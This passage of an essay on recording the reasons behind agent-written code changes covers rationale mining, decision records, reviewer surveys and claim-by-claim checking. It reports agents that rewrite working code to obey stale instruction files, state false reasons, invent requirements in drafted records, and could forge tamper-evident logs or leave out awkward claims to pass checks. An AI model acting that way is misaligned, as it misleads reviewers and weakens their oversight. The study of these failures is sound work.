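Commit messages could help or mislead an agent. In one project, a faulty change had added a call that cleared some data too early. Without the history, an agent deleted the call and broke three other tests. With the history, the agent read in the commit message what the call was for, kept it and moved it to the right place. In another project, the faulty change had deleted some necessary line breaks, which the message described as "redundant". One agent found the deletion and repeatedly proposed to undo it, but kept returning to the message and ran out of steps without changing anything. The agent that had split up the change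 supplied the misleading reason, guessing at another agent's purpose.

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026), six models built a small web service with and without an architecture description that included three architecture decision records (ADRs). They did better with the description. In some of the best runs, the agents cited the ADRs in code comments where two rules were hard to reconcile. But the description also contained rules, a file layout and a list of every web address the service had to handle, any of which could explain most of the improvement.

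The evidence that agents obey written decisions is stronger. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials with four models and found that agents overwhelmingly copy the code around them. When all the existing examples went against an agent's usual preference, it followed the examples in 359 of 360 trials. An agent that copies a value of 60 seconds from a neighbouring file is likewise following existing code. A written rule giving priority to a new approach made agents switch to it in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 for a code example of the new approach. The rules stated what to do but gave no reasons, so this result supports recording decisions more than recording rationales.

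Agents' obedience to written instructions is a problem when the text is out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects in which the instruction file, which agents read at the start of every session, contradicted the code. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly did what the file said. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Agents may be less likely to follow an outdated ADR, because Xu and Wu attribute the effect to the software presenting the file as an instruction, and an agent would normally open an ADR like any other file. This difference would disappear if a team copied its ADRs into the instruction file.

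Xu and Wu found that adding one sentence telling agents to follow the code when it disagrees with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This instruction works if the documentation is stale, but it would do harm if the code were outdated, as it was in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. An agent needs to determine which is current, and an ADR with an accurate status field provides some evidence.

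Giving agents more text does not always help them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that instruction files did not generally help agents complete tasks and raised costs by more than 20% on average. *REM* (2026), which proposes a memory system for coding agents, argues that notes on another agent's work add little for an agent that has already located a fault, and may mislead it.

A later agent may also read too much into notes on rejected options. Cheng (2026), in *From Experiments to Decisions*, studied the records of agents that ran long series of experiments. In one case, a coordinating agent correctly noted that an idea had been rejected only because it was not new, then summarised it as though measurements had ruled it out. Cheng recommends recording exactly what was tested, how far the result applies and what would justify trying again. For the shop, "Rejected: Add an index"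 would become "An index saved 20 milliseconds with 5,000 products on one server; test again if the catalogue passes 50,000."

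## Recovering reasons from issues, reviews and chat

Most changes have neither a decision record nor labelled notes in the commit message. Their reasons may still be found in bug reports, code reviews, email and chat, where developers argue about changes. Researchers call collecting these reasons afterwards "rationale mining".

Sun and colleagues give an example from OkHttp, a library that Java and Android programs use to send web requests. One commit removed support for ALPN, a feature that lets a program and a server agree on a protocol. The commit message, "Dropping ALPN support", gives only the goal. A comment in the changed file mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4. The rest is in two issues (bug reports or requests with a discussion underneath), where developers explain that a call that sets up ALPN was not safe to make from several threads at once and could crash an app. In one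 issue, they also discuss small workarounds to use until a corrected Android became widely available. Anyone who wants to know why OkHttp dropped ALPN has to find and read all four texts.

### From a commit to a summary

Argus, a tool that Sun and colleagues built, automates this search. It first links the commit to other documents by looking for issue numbers and web links in the commit message, asking GitHub which discussions mention the commit, and following references from one discussion to another. This can bring in the wrong material, because people mention commits for many reasons. Of the 339 documents that the same method collected for 63 commits, 48 were mainly about some other change. The method also misses any discussion that nobody linked. Sun and colleagues left out chat and mailing lists, partly because it is hard to tie a thread to a particular commit.

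A language model then checks each sentence in the documents and labels those that give reasons as goals, needs or rejected alternatives. Two people doing the same job by hand found reasons in only 253 of 2,602 sentences. The model's mistakes often come from labelling sentences without their context. In one OkHttp issue, somebody suggests a workaround, and a follow-up comment explains that the app already has it. Argus labelled the workaround as a rejected alternative, although it was never an option for this change. In a discussion from another project, Spring Boot, Argus gave the same label to a sentence that begins "Another option would be" and describes the solution the developers went on to choose.

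Finally, the model combines the labelled sentences into a short summary of each component. Errors from the earlier steps carry over. If the model missed the only sentence about a need, the summary leaves that need out, and if it mislabelled a stray suggestion, the summary may present an option that nobody considered.

Earlier tools mostly handled one kind of text. According to Sun and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues used Python's mailing lists to develop rules for finding reasons in email archives, and Alkadhi and colleagues trained classifiers on developers' chat messages. *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel* (2024) covers commit messages for the part of Linux that shuts down programs when memory runs out. DRMiner extracts proposed solutions and the arguments about them from issues in Jira, a task tracker. According to *Enhancing Automated Program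 Repair with Solution Design* (2024), this extraction is difficult because the discussions are noisy and interleaved, and people express reasons in many ways.

### What the records of 63 commits contained

Sun and colleagues first studied the 63 commits by hand to find out what there was to recover. The commits came from five widely used Java projects and dated from 2021 or earlier, before coding agents. Labelling the sentences and writing reference summaries took about 83 hours. The researchers looked for nine components of a rationale and found seven. They left out the five execution components, which they counted as available from version control, and benefits, which they could not reliably separate from needs.

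| Component | Commits with it, out of 63 | Where most of the sentences were |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 61 | Commit messages (47%) and pull requests (42%) |
| Need | 34 | Issues (45%) and pull requests (33%) |
| Alternatives | 9 | Issues (60%) and pull requests (25%) |
| Selected alternative | 4 | Code reviews (50%) and pull requests (33%) |
| Validation | 2 | Pull requests |
| Side effects | 2 | Code reviews and pull requests |
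| Maturity stage | 1 | Issues |
| Constraints | 0 | |
| Dependency | 0 | |

The commit messages give the goal of almost every change, but they give the need for only ten and mention no rejected alternatives. The issues and pull requests fill some of these gaps, but the researchers still found no stated need for 29 of the 63 commits. The absence of constraints from these records is more worrying for a later developer. The online shop's rule that no price may be more than five minutes old is a constraint, and if the shop's developers kept similar records, no tool could recover the rule from them.

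### What 51.4% and 93.2% mean

Sun and colleagues used 13 of the commits to develop Argus's prompts and the other 50 to test it, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the model. On the test commits, Argus found 164 of the 176 reasons in the documents, a recall of 93.2%. It assigned 319 labels in total, and the other 155 marked something that was not a reason, so its precision was 51.4%.

These averages combine very different results. Precision was 76.6% for goals, 39.2% for needs and 15.4% for alternatives. A reader can usually get the goal from the commit message anyway, but alternatives are the hardest component to find by other means, and Argus is least reliable at identifying them. It labelled 52 sentences as rejected alternatives, and only eight of them were. The documents contained just ten rejected alternatives, so the 15.4% figure is rough.

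Sun and colleagues favoured recall because the summarising step cannot use a sentence that the search missed, whereas it or a developer can discard a wrong one. This is reasonable in principle, but the summarising step often kept the wrong sentences. The researchers scored Argus's summaries of alternatives for 14 commits, and for nine of these the documents mention no alternatives. Likewise, nine of the 33 summaries of needs were for commits whose documents mention no needs. The summaries of goals were much better, averaging 4.5 out of 5 for covering what the documents contained, compared with 3.5 for needs and 2.1 for alternatives.

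Newer models had lower precision with the same prompt, at 42.3% for GPT-5.2 and 29.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may overinterpret background remarks. The prompt seems to explain part of the drop, because GPT-5.2 reached 52.4% with a version written for it. Later models, which the study did not include, may well do better.

Twelve Java programmers also assessed the summaries, each looking at two or three commits. They agreed that the summary helped them understand the reasons in 29 of 35 ratings, and that it could save effort in 30 of 35. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these are opinions. Nobody tested whether the programmers had understood the changes correctly, and no comparison group worked without summaries. One participant noticed that a rationale "did not match the commit". Participants most often asked for a link from each summary to its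 sources. Argus already records the sentences it uses, so these links should be easy to add, and they would let a reader catch many of the false alternatives in a few seconds.

### Gaps that a fluent summary can hide

Recovery can find only reasons that somebody wrote down or said in a recorded meeting. When there are none, the output should be something like "no reason found in the commit message, two issues and one review", so that a maintainer knows to ask a colleague. A language model can just as easily produce a fluent paragraph instead, and readers couldn't tell from the wording which parts have a source.

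One partial remedy is to make the model quote its source. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied the instructions that coding agents send to their models along with each user's request. They traced changes in the instructions of four open-source agents to 496 pull requests and separate commits, and had a model find and quote the stated reasons. A program checked that the quoted words were in the source. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may still explain something other than the change.

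Some reason appeared in 90% of the 496 cases, but only 48% gave a reason for the change to the instructions. The other 42% explained only the code change that came with it, such as a new feature. A tool that checked only whether a pull request contained a reason would make these records look almost twice as complete as they are. Pull requests were still useful, since 7% of them gave no reason at all, compared with 38% of the commits made outside one. Paixão and colleagues also looked at changes to the rules on permissions and risky operations. Of the 24 cases that gave any reason, only two mentioned safety. The developers may have had safety in mind in some of the others, but the records don't show whether they did.

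Meetings raise the same difficulty, because people think aloud in them. *GADR*, the tool that drafts ADRs from meeting transcripts, first extracts possible decisions. It then checks the list for overlaps, omissions and noise, and revises it, before looking up background material and writing each record. In a trial on five transcripts, four from student teams and one from senior researchers, it covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that experienced architects had listed. The students agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 ratings.

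However, GADR sometimes recorded tentative ideas as decisions. One student pointed out that the team had discussed a Python script only as a possibility. In another project, the tool listed a cloud service as a rejected option although the team had only discussed it tentatively. The background material caused a different kind of error. The record for an online game included requirements to support more than 5,000 daily users and the 500 simultaneous connections mentioned earlier, but nobody had said either number in the meeting. The system had kept its sources, so the researchers could trace both numbers to an ADR from an unrelated project, which GADR had retrieved because it covered a similar subject. Both requirements would have looked believable to someone who read only the finished record.

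### When an agent works alone

A coding agent working alone may leave no issue, email or chat to search, because it has no colleagues to persuade and review starts only when it has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their agents' work and links it to commits. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. The transcript may therefore be the only place where a person wrote down a reason for the code, such as "No, the prices can't be that old."

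The agent's own reasons are harder to recover. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), the log of a session on GitHub's cloud agents holds the prompt, the agent's reasoning text and every command with its result. But even a complete list of commands may not explain a choice. If the log shows that the shop's agent opened a neighbouring file containing the number 60 and then wrote a 60-second cache, the agent may have copied the number or had another reason that it never wrote down. Written reasoning is also often missing. Baumann and colleagues' collection has reasoning traces for just over 6,600 of its sessions.

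When an agent states a reason during the work, the statement at least dates from the time of the choice, but it can still be wrong. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects and lets developers add their own conversion functions. The user wanted a mode that keeps the valid fields when others fail. Before editing, the agent wrote that it would add a separate code path and leave the existing code alone, because the new path could still call the developers' functions. An AI reviewer read this message and tested the claim with a function that always returns 999. The new path returned 1, which showed that the reason preserved in the log rested on a false assumption.

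Luo and colleagues then measured how much trajectories help AI reviewers in general. Three coding agents attempted 113 tasks, and a model listed the problems in their code by comparing it with reference solutions. Reviewers with the diff and the repository found 23.0% of the listed problems. Adding the whole trajectory raised this to 25.9%, though results were slightly worse in two of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. Reviewers given the whole trajectory opened only about a tenth of its text. They found 29.0% when the trajectory included only messages, without commands and outputs. The best method, which found 30.4%, had the reviewer first list facts and questions, each linked to an event in the trajectory. Some of these gains may have little to do with the agent's reasons, because the trajectories also contained the user's request, which reviewers without a trajectory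 did not have.

Another approach is to turn the transcript into a specification. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) had a model write one from the transcript and the diff, including a section on intent and rationale. A second agent then rebuilt the change from the specification alone. Across 72 projects from a company's internal coding sessions, the rebuilt code scored an average of 5.06 out of 6 on tests and other checks, and 5.74 after the system had revised the specifications. These scores are good evidence that a specification describes what the code must do, but little evidence that its stated reasons are correct, because an agent told to "keep the result for 60 seconds" would build the same cache whatever reason came with the instruction.

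This depends on somebody keeping the log and being able to find it. Agent software usually saves transcripts, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that existing tools do not link a session to the commit it produced. Running the agent again is no substitute, since the agent can handle the same request differently. Teams also have good reasons to delete logs. *Soei* (2026) found text resembling passwords or access keys in 16 of the 45 sessions it examined.

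Summaries of session logs are easier to store than full logs, but they may lose the agent's reasons. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries in a scientific software project "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making". The paper suggests keeping full logs of recent work and compressed logs of older work. This saves space, but people are most likely to need a log years later, when nobody remembers the change. A developer who asks in three years why the cache lasts 60 seconds would get the compressed version.

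## Whether AI authorship removes the cost of recording reasons

Nobody would need to recover reasons from old logs if the author of each change wrote them down at the time. People usually didn't, and the most common explanation is that writing them takes effort. A coding agent can write a page of reasons in seconds, so AI may seem to have solved the problem as a side effect.

### The argument from cheap writing

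The optimistic argument is that rationales were missing mainly because they took too long to write, and that agents can write them with almost no effort. If both premises are true, a project whose code comes from agents can have a good record of every change with no extra work.

The first premise is at least partly right. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor records to developers' lack of motivation and effort, and cites a survey in which practitioners gave "no time/budget" as a reason. But the earlier systems also failed because records went stale and were hard to find, and an agent that writes ten times as much text could make both problems worse.

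The second premise is true of text in general, but text that is easy to produce does not always contain reasons. Stetsenko observes that when an agent writes a commit message, it typically summarises the diff. A reviewer who has read the dozen changed lines learns nothing from "Add a 60-second cache to the product query". The instructions that projects keep for their agents often lack reasons too. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of such instructions came without a reason.

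A team can ask its agents for more than a summary. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) recommends that agents attach a short design rationale, evidence that the tests ran and a confidence score, because reviewers are often unsure what a design choice was for or whether the testing was adequate. The paper predicts that this would reduce reviewers' effort, which is plausible when they would otherwise have to guess. But the prediction depends on a third premise that optimists seldom state, which is that a record creates little work for other people once it exists.

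### An account in minutes

A simple sum shows why the third premise matters. Suppose that *N* people read the record of a change and that each has a chance *p* of needing it. A person who needs it saves *b* minutes. Against this, somebody spends *w* minutes writing the record, *c* minutes checking that it is right and *m* minutes keeping it up to date, and each reader spends *r* minutes reading it. Then

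net value = *N* × *p* × *b* − (*w* + *c* + *N* × *r* + *m*)

Suppose a record has ten readers, and each has a one in ten chance of needing it and would save an hour if they did. A developer might write a short record in half an hour. An agent can write a longer one almost instantly, but someone has to check it.

| Minutes | Short human record | Longer AI record |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved (10 × 0.1 × 60) | 60 | 60 |
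| Writing | 30 | 0 |
| Checking | 0 | 15 |
| Reading by ten people | 20 (2 each) | 50 (5 each) |
| Upkeep | 5 | 5 |
| Net value | +5 | −10 |

The figures are invented, and slightly different ones would change the result. They also favor the human record, since people misremember their reasons too, and ten minutes spent checking that record would turn its gain into a loss. Still, they show how the saving can disappear, because the agent saves the developer 30 minutes of writing but other people spend 45 more minutes checking and reading.

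Reading time matters most when a record has many readers. On average, each reader gains *p* × *b* − *r* minutes, which is four minutes for the short human record and one for the long AI record. The human record needs nine readers to make up for the time spent producing it, and the AI record needs 20. If the AI record took seven minutes to read, each additional reader would add to the loss.

Nobody seems to have measured all these quantities for real rationales, but there is some evidence that people spend time checking AI output they are shown. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that suggested code to fix problems reviewers had pointed out. Reviews took over 5% longer, and the team found that reviewers were stopping to check the suggestions. The slowdown went away when the tool showed the suggestions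 only to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers. These suggestions were patches rather than reasons, and checking a reason such as "an index made little difference" may well take longer than reading a patch.

### What would make the AI record worthwhile

The easiest remedy is a shorter record. If the agent's text took two minutes to read instead of five, the AI record would save 20 minutes, more than the human record saves. But the agent would have to keep the right two sentences. For the shop's cache, these are probably the ones about the five-minute limit on old prices and the failed index, not an explanation of how caches work.

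Another remedy is to keep the record out of the way until somebody needs it, as Meta did with its patches. If only the one reader in ten who needs the record opens it, the net gain is 35 minutes for the AI record and 23 for the human one. But people don't always know when they need a record. A developer who sees no harm in raising a setting from 60 seconds to 600 has no obvious reason to open the file that mentions the limit.

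A team could also skip the check. It would then gain five minutes per AI record, the same as for a human one, if the AI records are almost always right. Suppose a wrong record wastes two hours of its reader's time instead of saving an hour. The gain disappears once about 3% of records are wrong. Above about 8%, the team would do better to check every record, if checking catches all the errors.

The biggest change would come from having agents read the records. Their reading takes no human time, so *r* would be zero and the AI record in the table would gain 40 minutes, as long as the hour it saves is still a person's. Some evidence supports this. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) tested Claude Code with and without Brief, a product that supplies agents with a company's decisions. Two tasks, splitting long lists into pages and adding a dark colour scheme, depended on decisions documented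 only outside the code. Claude Code scored 0% on these without Brief and 100% with it. On two other tasks, the code already showed every relevant decision, and Claude Code scored 100% either way. Overall, Brief raised the total cost from $4.13 to $5.28 but cut the cost per task that was ready to merge from $2.07 to $0.66. Those figures imply that eight tasks were ready to merge instead of two, which is a large saving in a small test.

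More general text seems to help agents much less. The instruction files that Gloaguen tested made no clear difference overall, but those written by the projects' own developers did significantly better than AI-written ones. Gloaguen advises teams to leave out AI-written files for now. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python projects, though it could not rule out a gain of less than about 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files did reduce unnecessary runs of the full test suite. Together, these results suggest that a record is worth an agent's attention when it contains a decision the agent could not have worked out from the code.

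Agents also make wrong records more harmful, because they tend to take the text as true. Ghimire and Damian checked two kinds of statement in the instruction files of 3,346 projects. When a statement that named a file or folder went out of date, developers fixed it in 61% of cases, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The second kind was a rule about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules on the day they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. A design reason is probably closer to the second kind. A simple program can detect that a folder has moved, but not that "the shop changes its prices about once an hour" has stopped being true.

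### Reasons that experts gave and reasons that models generated

In the table, both records save an hour for whoever needs them, which assumes that the agent's record contains the reasons that reader is looking for. Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this with 100 software architecture decisions, 50 from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 50 from GitHub issues and discussions. For each one, they extracted the problem, the decision and the arguments human experts had given for it. They then gave five language models the problem and the decision, and asked for the rationale.

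They tried three methods. The first was a plain request. The second was a template that took the model through the advantages, the disadvantages and the trade-off between them. The third was a team of five agents that looked up background material, analysed the decision from several angles and reviewed one another's work. The table below shows precision and recall against the experts' arguments.

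| Method | Arguments per decision | Precision | Recall | Helpful but not from the experts | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.55 | 0.278 | 0.627 | 64.5% | 3.2% |
| Template | 5.77 | 0.237 | 0.684 | 69.4% | 2.3% |
| Team of agents | 5.31 | 0.267 | 0.715 | 67.6% | 1.6% |

The experts gave only 1.98 arguments per decision on average, so precision would have been low even if the models had found every one. The last two columns are shares of all the models' arguments, and the researchers could not judge the remaining 4 to 5%. The abstract describes the helpful share as a share of the extra arguments only, which understates how many of those were helpful (about nine in ten).

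These results are good for finding considerations that bear on a decision, but less good for learning why somebody made it. An argument counted as "helpful" if it was correct and relevant, even if it might not have been the main reason for the choice. A model asked to justify the shop's cache might say that caching reduces the load on the database, which would be true even if the agent had copied the cache from a neighbouring file. The models had to defend choices that somebody else had already made, and with the plain request, only 16% of their rationales discussed any weakness in the choice.

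The models' rationales also tended to leave out reasons that came from experience with a particular project. In one case, developers had based their software on Debian, a version of Linux. The experts mentioned the time people would lose adapting code written for other versions, but the models' rationales typically lacked such arguments. Some errors came from general reasoning that did not fit the case. GPT-3.5 produced the argument that running parts of a program as separate processes would use the computer's resources more efficiently, which left out the overhead of passing data between them.

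Misleading arguments made up 1.6 to 3.2% of all arguments, and each rationale contained about five arguments. There were between 8 and 14 misleading arguments for every 100 rationales. If each was in a different rationale and was the argument its reader relied on, skipping the check would no longer make sense in the example above. That is the worst case, since a reader might well rely on one of the other four arguments.

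The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which were already old when it appeared. Their training data ended between 2021 and April 2023. Zhou and colleagues chose them partly because people posted all the decisions later, so the training data could not have included them. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about separate processes. It is less clear that they would be better at giving the experts' own reasons, because a model has no information about a team's past trouble with other versions of Linux unless somebody provides it.

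Newer work has mostly given the models more information. *GADR*, for example, starts from what people said in meetings, and its records were more consistent than those from a single request to a model. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) notes that evaluations of AI for architecture work are still often small.

### What reviewers want from the author

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about reviewing pull requests written largely by AI. About half had reviewed more than 40 of them. Most respondents did not want to reject such work outright, but they wanted a reason specific to the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a named person who would look after the code.

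Respondents gave passing tests less weight when the author was an AI. The survey asked how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if all its tests passed. For a change meant to tidy the code without altering its behaviour, 52.3% were likely to accept a human's work and 19.7% an AI's. For simple cleanup, the figures were 86.2% and 73.6%. The effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these differences, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on human explanation.

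A written description alone did not reassure the survey respondents. When asked what would make them postpone or skip a review, they most often cited a vague or generic AI-generated description (64.9%), ahead of missing tests and very large changes (51.0% each). By contrast, 81.2% thought testing evidence beyond "it works for me" would do a lot for a newcomer's credibility, and 82.4% said the same of a professional response to feedback.

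Rahman and colleagues explain this with signalling theory, the idea that people judge a hidden quality by a visible sign that is hard to fake. A clear description used to be a fairly good sign that its author had thought about the change, because writing one took thought. Now that an agent can write it, the description shows much less about the person who submits it. The half hour in the human column of the table therefore also gave the reader some evidence that somebody understood the change.

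They use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a pull request looks complete but leaves its intent, scope, testing or ownership unclear. In the sum above, this debt would appear as a larger *c* and *r*. One respondent objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". However, the survey recorded opinions rather than review times, its respondents were volunteers, and the questionnaire itself brought up low-effort AI submissions. It is therefore better evidence that reviewers feel this burden than of how large the burden is.

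A third of the respondents' 171 usable suggestions for team rules asked for evidence suited to the type of change. For a database change, one respondent wanted the database's plan for running the query, the size of the table used for testing and a note on how to undo the change. For the shop's cache, the equivalent would be loading times before and after the change, along with a history of price changes. An agent could collect all of this with little effort, and a reviewer could check it faster than a page of argument.

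### Rules that make a person answer for the work

Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars, which found policies on AI in 118. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required a human to be involved. The operating systems Gentoo and NetBSD, and QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, restrict or reject AI-generated contributions. Fedora, another operating system, allows them but, like LLVM, holds the human contributor responsible for the result. According to Rahman and colleagues, such policies mainly cover whether people may use AI and who is accountable. They give less attention to what a contribution must contain, although many of the survey's respondents wanted rules on this.

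Accepting responsibility in writing is easy. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, goes further for its 2027 meeting by requiring authors to explain their papers on video. The programme committee writes in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee worried about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results, and it expected a flood of papers. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years.

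STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20-to-30-minute talk on the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors had to overcome. At least one author must be visible and give the talk in person, although AI may help with the slides and the editing. If the authors upload no video, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC also requires every listed author to be human, limits each to five submissions and makes authors disclose any substantial use of AI.

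In the sum above, the rule deliberately increases the author's effort again and lets reviewers decide whether to spend any time on the result. This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a person understands the work, but the evidence is imperfect because an author could rehearse an AI-written script. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. A good talk also doesn't make the proof correct, so STOC requires the paper to stand on its own and forbids authors to correct errors in the video. The committee calls the policies experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027.

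A 20-minute video would be impractical for most software changes. A team that received 320 changes a day would have to record more than 100 hours of explanation daily. But reviewers can ask for the same kind of evidence on a smaller scale. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.6% said that if they suspected a newcomer of submitting low-effort AI work, they would ask the newcomer to show some understanding of the change before reviewing it. For the cache, asking why it lasts 60 seconds might be enough. A good answer would show that the developer can defend the number, though the agent may have chosen it for a different reason.

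## Turning a rationale into claims that can be checked

A rationale is easier to check one claim at a time, because its claims usually need different checks. For example, the rationale for setting a value to 60 seconds might say that the specification allows it and that it will work during next week's sale. A reviewer can check the first claim by reading the specification, but the second can't be settled until the sale is over.

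### The procedure

1. Split the rationale into single claims. A sentence with "because" or "so" in it usually contains at least two.
2. Label each claim by type.
3. Attach the evidence, such as a document, a log or a branch of the code, and give its exact location.
4. Run the check that suits the type.
5. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted, pending or unsupported, and leave the failures in the record.

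Most of what a rationale contains falls into six types of claim. A requirement is a condition the change must meet. An observation reports something that happened, often a measurement. A comparison sets the chosen option against a rejected one. A causal explanation gives the mechanism behind an effect. A prediction describes results that aren't yet available. A statement of motive explains why the author chose the option.

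A claim's type determines what counts as evidence for it. A passing test can support an observation but not a claim about motive. *Pramana* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that rely on one another's claims, applies the same principle to four types: measurement, inference, analogy and citation. Software checks a measurement by fetching the original record and comparing the values. It checks a citation by fetching the source and assessing whether the agent cited it faithfully. A requirement is roughly a citation in this scheme, and an observation is a measurement. *Pramana* has no type for predictions or motives, probably because the protocol covers claims that another party can verify from a source it already holds.

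Software can do much of the checking. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with an evidence type and a pointer to its source. A program retrieves the source and checks exact values against it. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model receives only the claim and the retrieved text, without the agent's surrounding argument. In one example, an agent claimed to have emailed a report. The program could not retrieve the cited source, so it rejected the claim, which stayed in the record.

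### The cache change, claim by claim

Take a second shop, which has a slow page for each of its products and a stricter rule about old prices. Its agent adds a cache inside the web service and writes:

> The cache keeps results for 60 seconds, and the specification allows product data to be that old. The 95th-percentile response time fell from 180 to 60 ms because most requests no longer wait for the database. A database index reduced it only to 140 ms. I rejected a separate cache server to avoid a new dependency. The page will stay under 100 ms during next week's sale.

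(The 95th-percentile response time is the time within which 95% of requests finish.) The five sentences contain seven claims, not counting the 60-second lifetime, which the diff already shows.

| Claim | Evidence | Check | How it could pass and still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirement:** the specification allows data 60 seconds old | The clause and the document's version | Read the clause | The database copy that the service reads runs 20 seconds behind, so some prices are 80 seconds old |
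| **Observation:** response time fell from 180 to 60 ms | The load-test script, raw timings and both versions of the code | Rerun the script on both versions | The script requests one popular page again and again |
| **Comparison:** an index reached 140 ms | The branch with the index, and its timings | Rerun the same script on the branch | The agent indexed one column, and an index on two would have reached 50 ms |
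| **Comparison:** a separate cache server would add a dependency | The list of services the shop runs | Look for a cache server on the list | Only a shared cache would show the same price on all four of the shop's web servers |
| **Causal explanation:** the page is faster because most requests skip the database | Query counts and timings with the cache on and off | Turn the cache off in the new version and rerun the script | The cache also skips the formatting of results, which accounts for most of the saving |
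| **Prediction:** under 100 ms during the sale | A dated entry with the number and the period | Compare it with the logs after the sale | Half the expected visitors come |
| **Motive:** the agent rejected the server to avoid a dependency | A reason logged before the choice | Rerun the agent in a copy of the project that already has a cache server | The agent uses the server only because the existing code does |

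The response-time claim shows how an exact, repeatable check can still mislead. Suppose the script requests one page 50 times a second. Only one request in 3,000 misses the cache, so the 95th percentile is the response time of a cached request. Real visitors request thousands of different pages, and the cache seldom helps with the many that get less than one visit a minute. If 10% of real requests miss the cache, the slowest 5% will mostly be misses, and the 95th percentile may be little better than before. A script that replays a sample of real traffic would reveal this.

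The check on the causal explanation has a smaller gap. If the response time goes back to 180 ms with the cache off, the cache caused the improvement, but the result doesn't show how. If formatting took most of the time, the shop could have sped that up instead and kept its prices current.

The claim about the agent's motive is the hardest to support because agents readily copy existing code. Testing it better requires several controlled reruns, and without them the claim should stay marked as unsupported.

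If all the other checks succeed, the record will have five supported claims, one pending and one unsupported. The reviewer can then probably merge the change despite the uncertain motive.

However, the procedure tests only the claims that the agent made. An agent could pass every check by leaving out awkward claims, such as those about what a customer sees when four web servers hold four different copies of a price. The table also doesn't establish that avoiding a new dependency is worth that confusion. The shop has to decide that, although the measurements can help.

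### Rejected options and dated reasons

If an agent reports that "a database index reached only 140 ms" but has deleted the code for the index, nobody can rerun that code to check the claim. To make the claim checkable, the agent should save the index on a separate branch, with the test script, the raw timings, the size of the database and the version of the database software. Anyone can then run the same test on both the index and the chosen option. Storing the branch costs very little, but after a year of other changes it may no longer run, and the saved timings will be the only evidence left.

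A saved branch also lets a reviewer see how hard the agent tried. An agent that spends two hours tuning the cache and five minutes on the index has not compared them fairly. The comparison is also unfair if the agent reports the fastest of 20 load tests on the cache but runs the test only once on the index, even though both numbers are accurate. The record should therefore include every run, not only the ones the agent quotes.

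The agent needs to record and date its reasons and predictions before it sees the results. Suppose it writes "an index will do if it gets below 100 ms" and then measures 140 ms. The index has failed a standard that the agent set without knowing the result. If the agent writes nothing until after the measurement, it can call 140 ms too slow because it prefers the cache, or good enough because it prefers the index. Similarly, if it writes its prediction after the sale, when the page has already taken 95 ms, it can easily claim that it expected "under 100 ms".

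The agent should not control the timestamps on its claims. Git lets the author of a commit set its date, so that date alone is weak evidence of when its contents were written. In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) describe a tool that logs each of an agent's claims with the time it was made. The tool only adds entries, and it signs each one with a secret key so that later alterations can be detected. They acknowledge that an agent that can read the key can forge the log.

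Even a genuine early date shows only that the reason came first, not that it was correct, as in the cattrs case.

### A reason with every command

*The Epistemic Agent* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent that must give a reason for every action. Each command to the operating system needs a type and a reason of at least 20 characters. If either is missing, the software doesn't run the command and returns an error for the agent to fix. The tools for reading and editing files need only a reason, because the tool determines the type.

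| Type | What the agent is doing | Example from the cache change |
|---|---|---|
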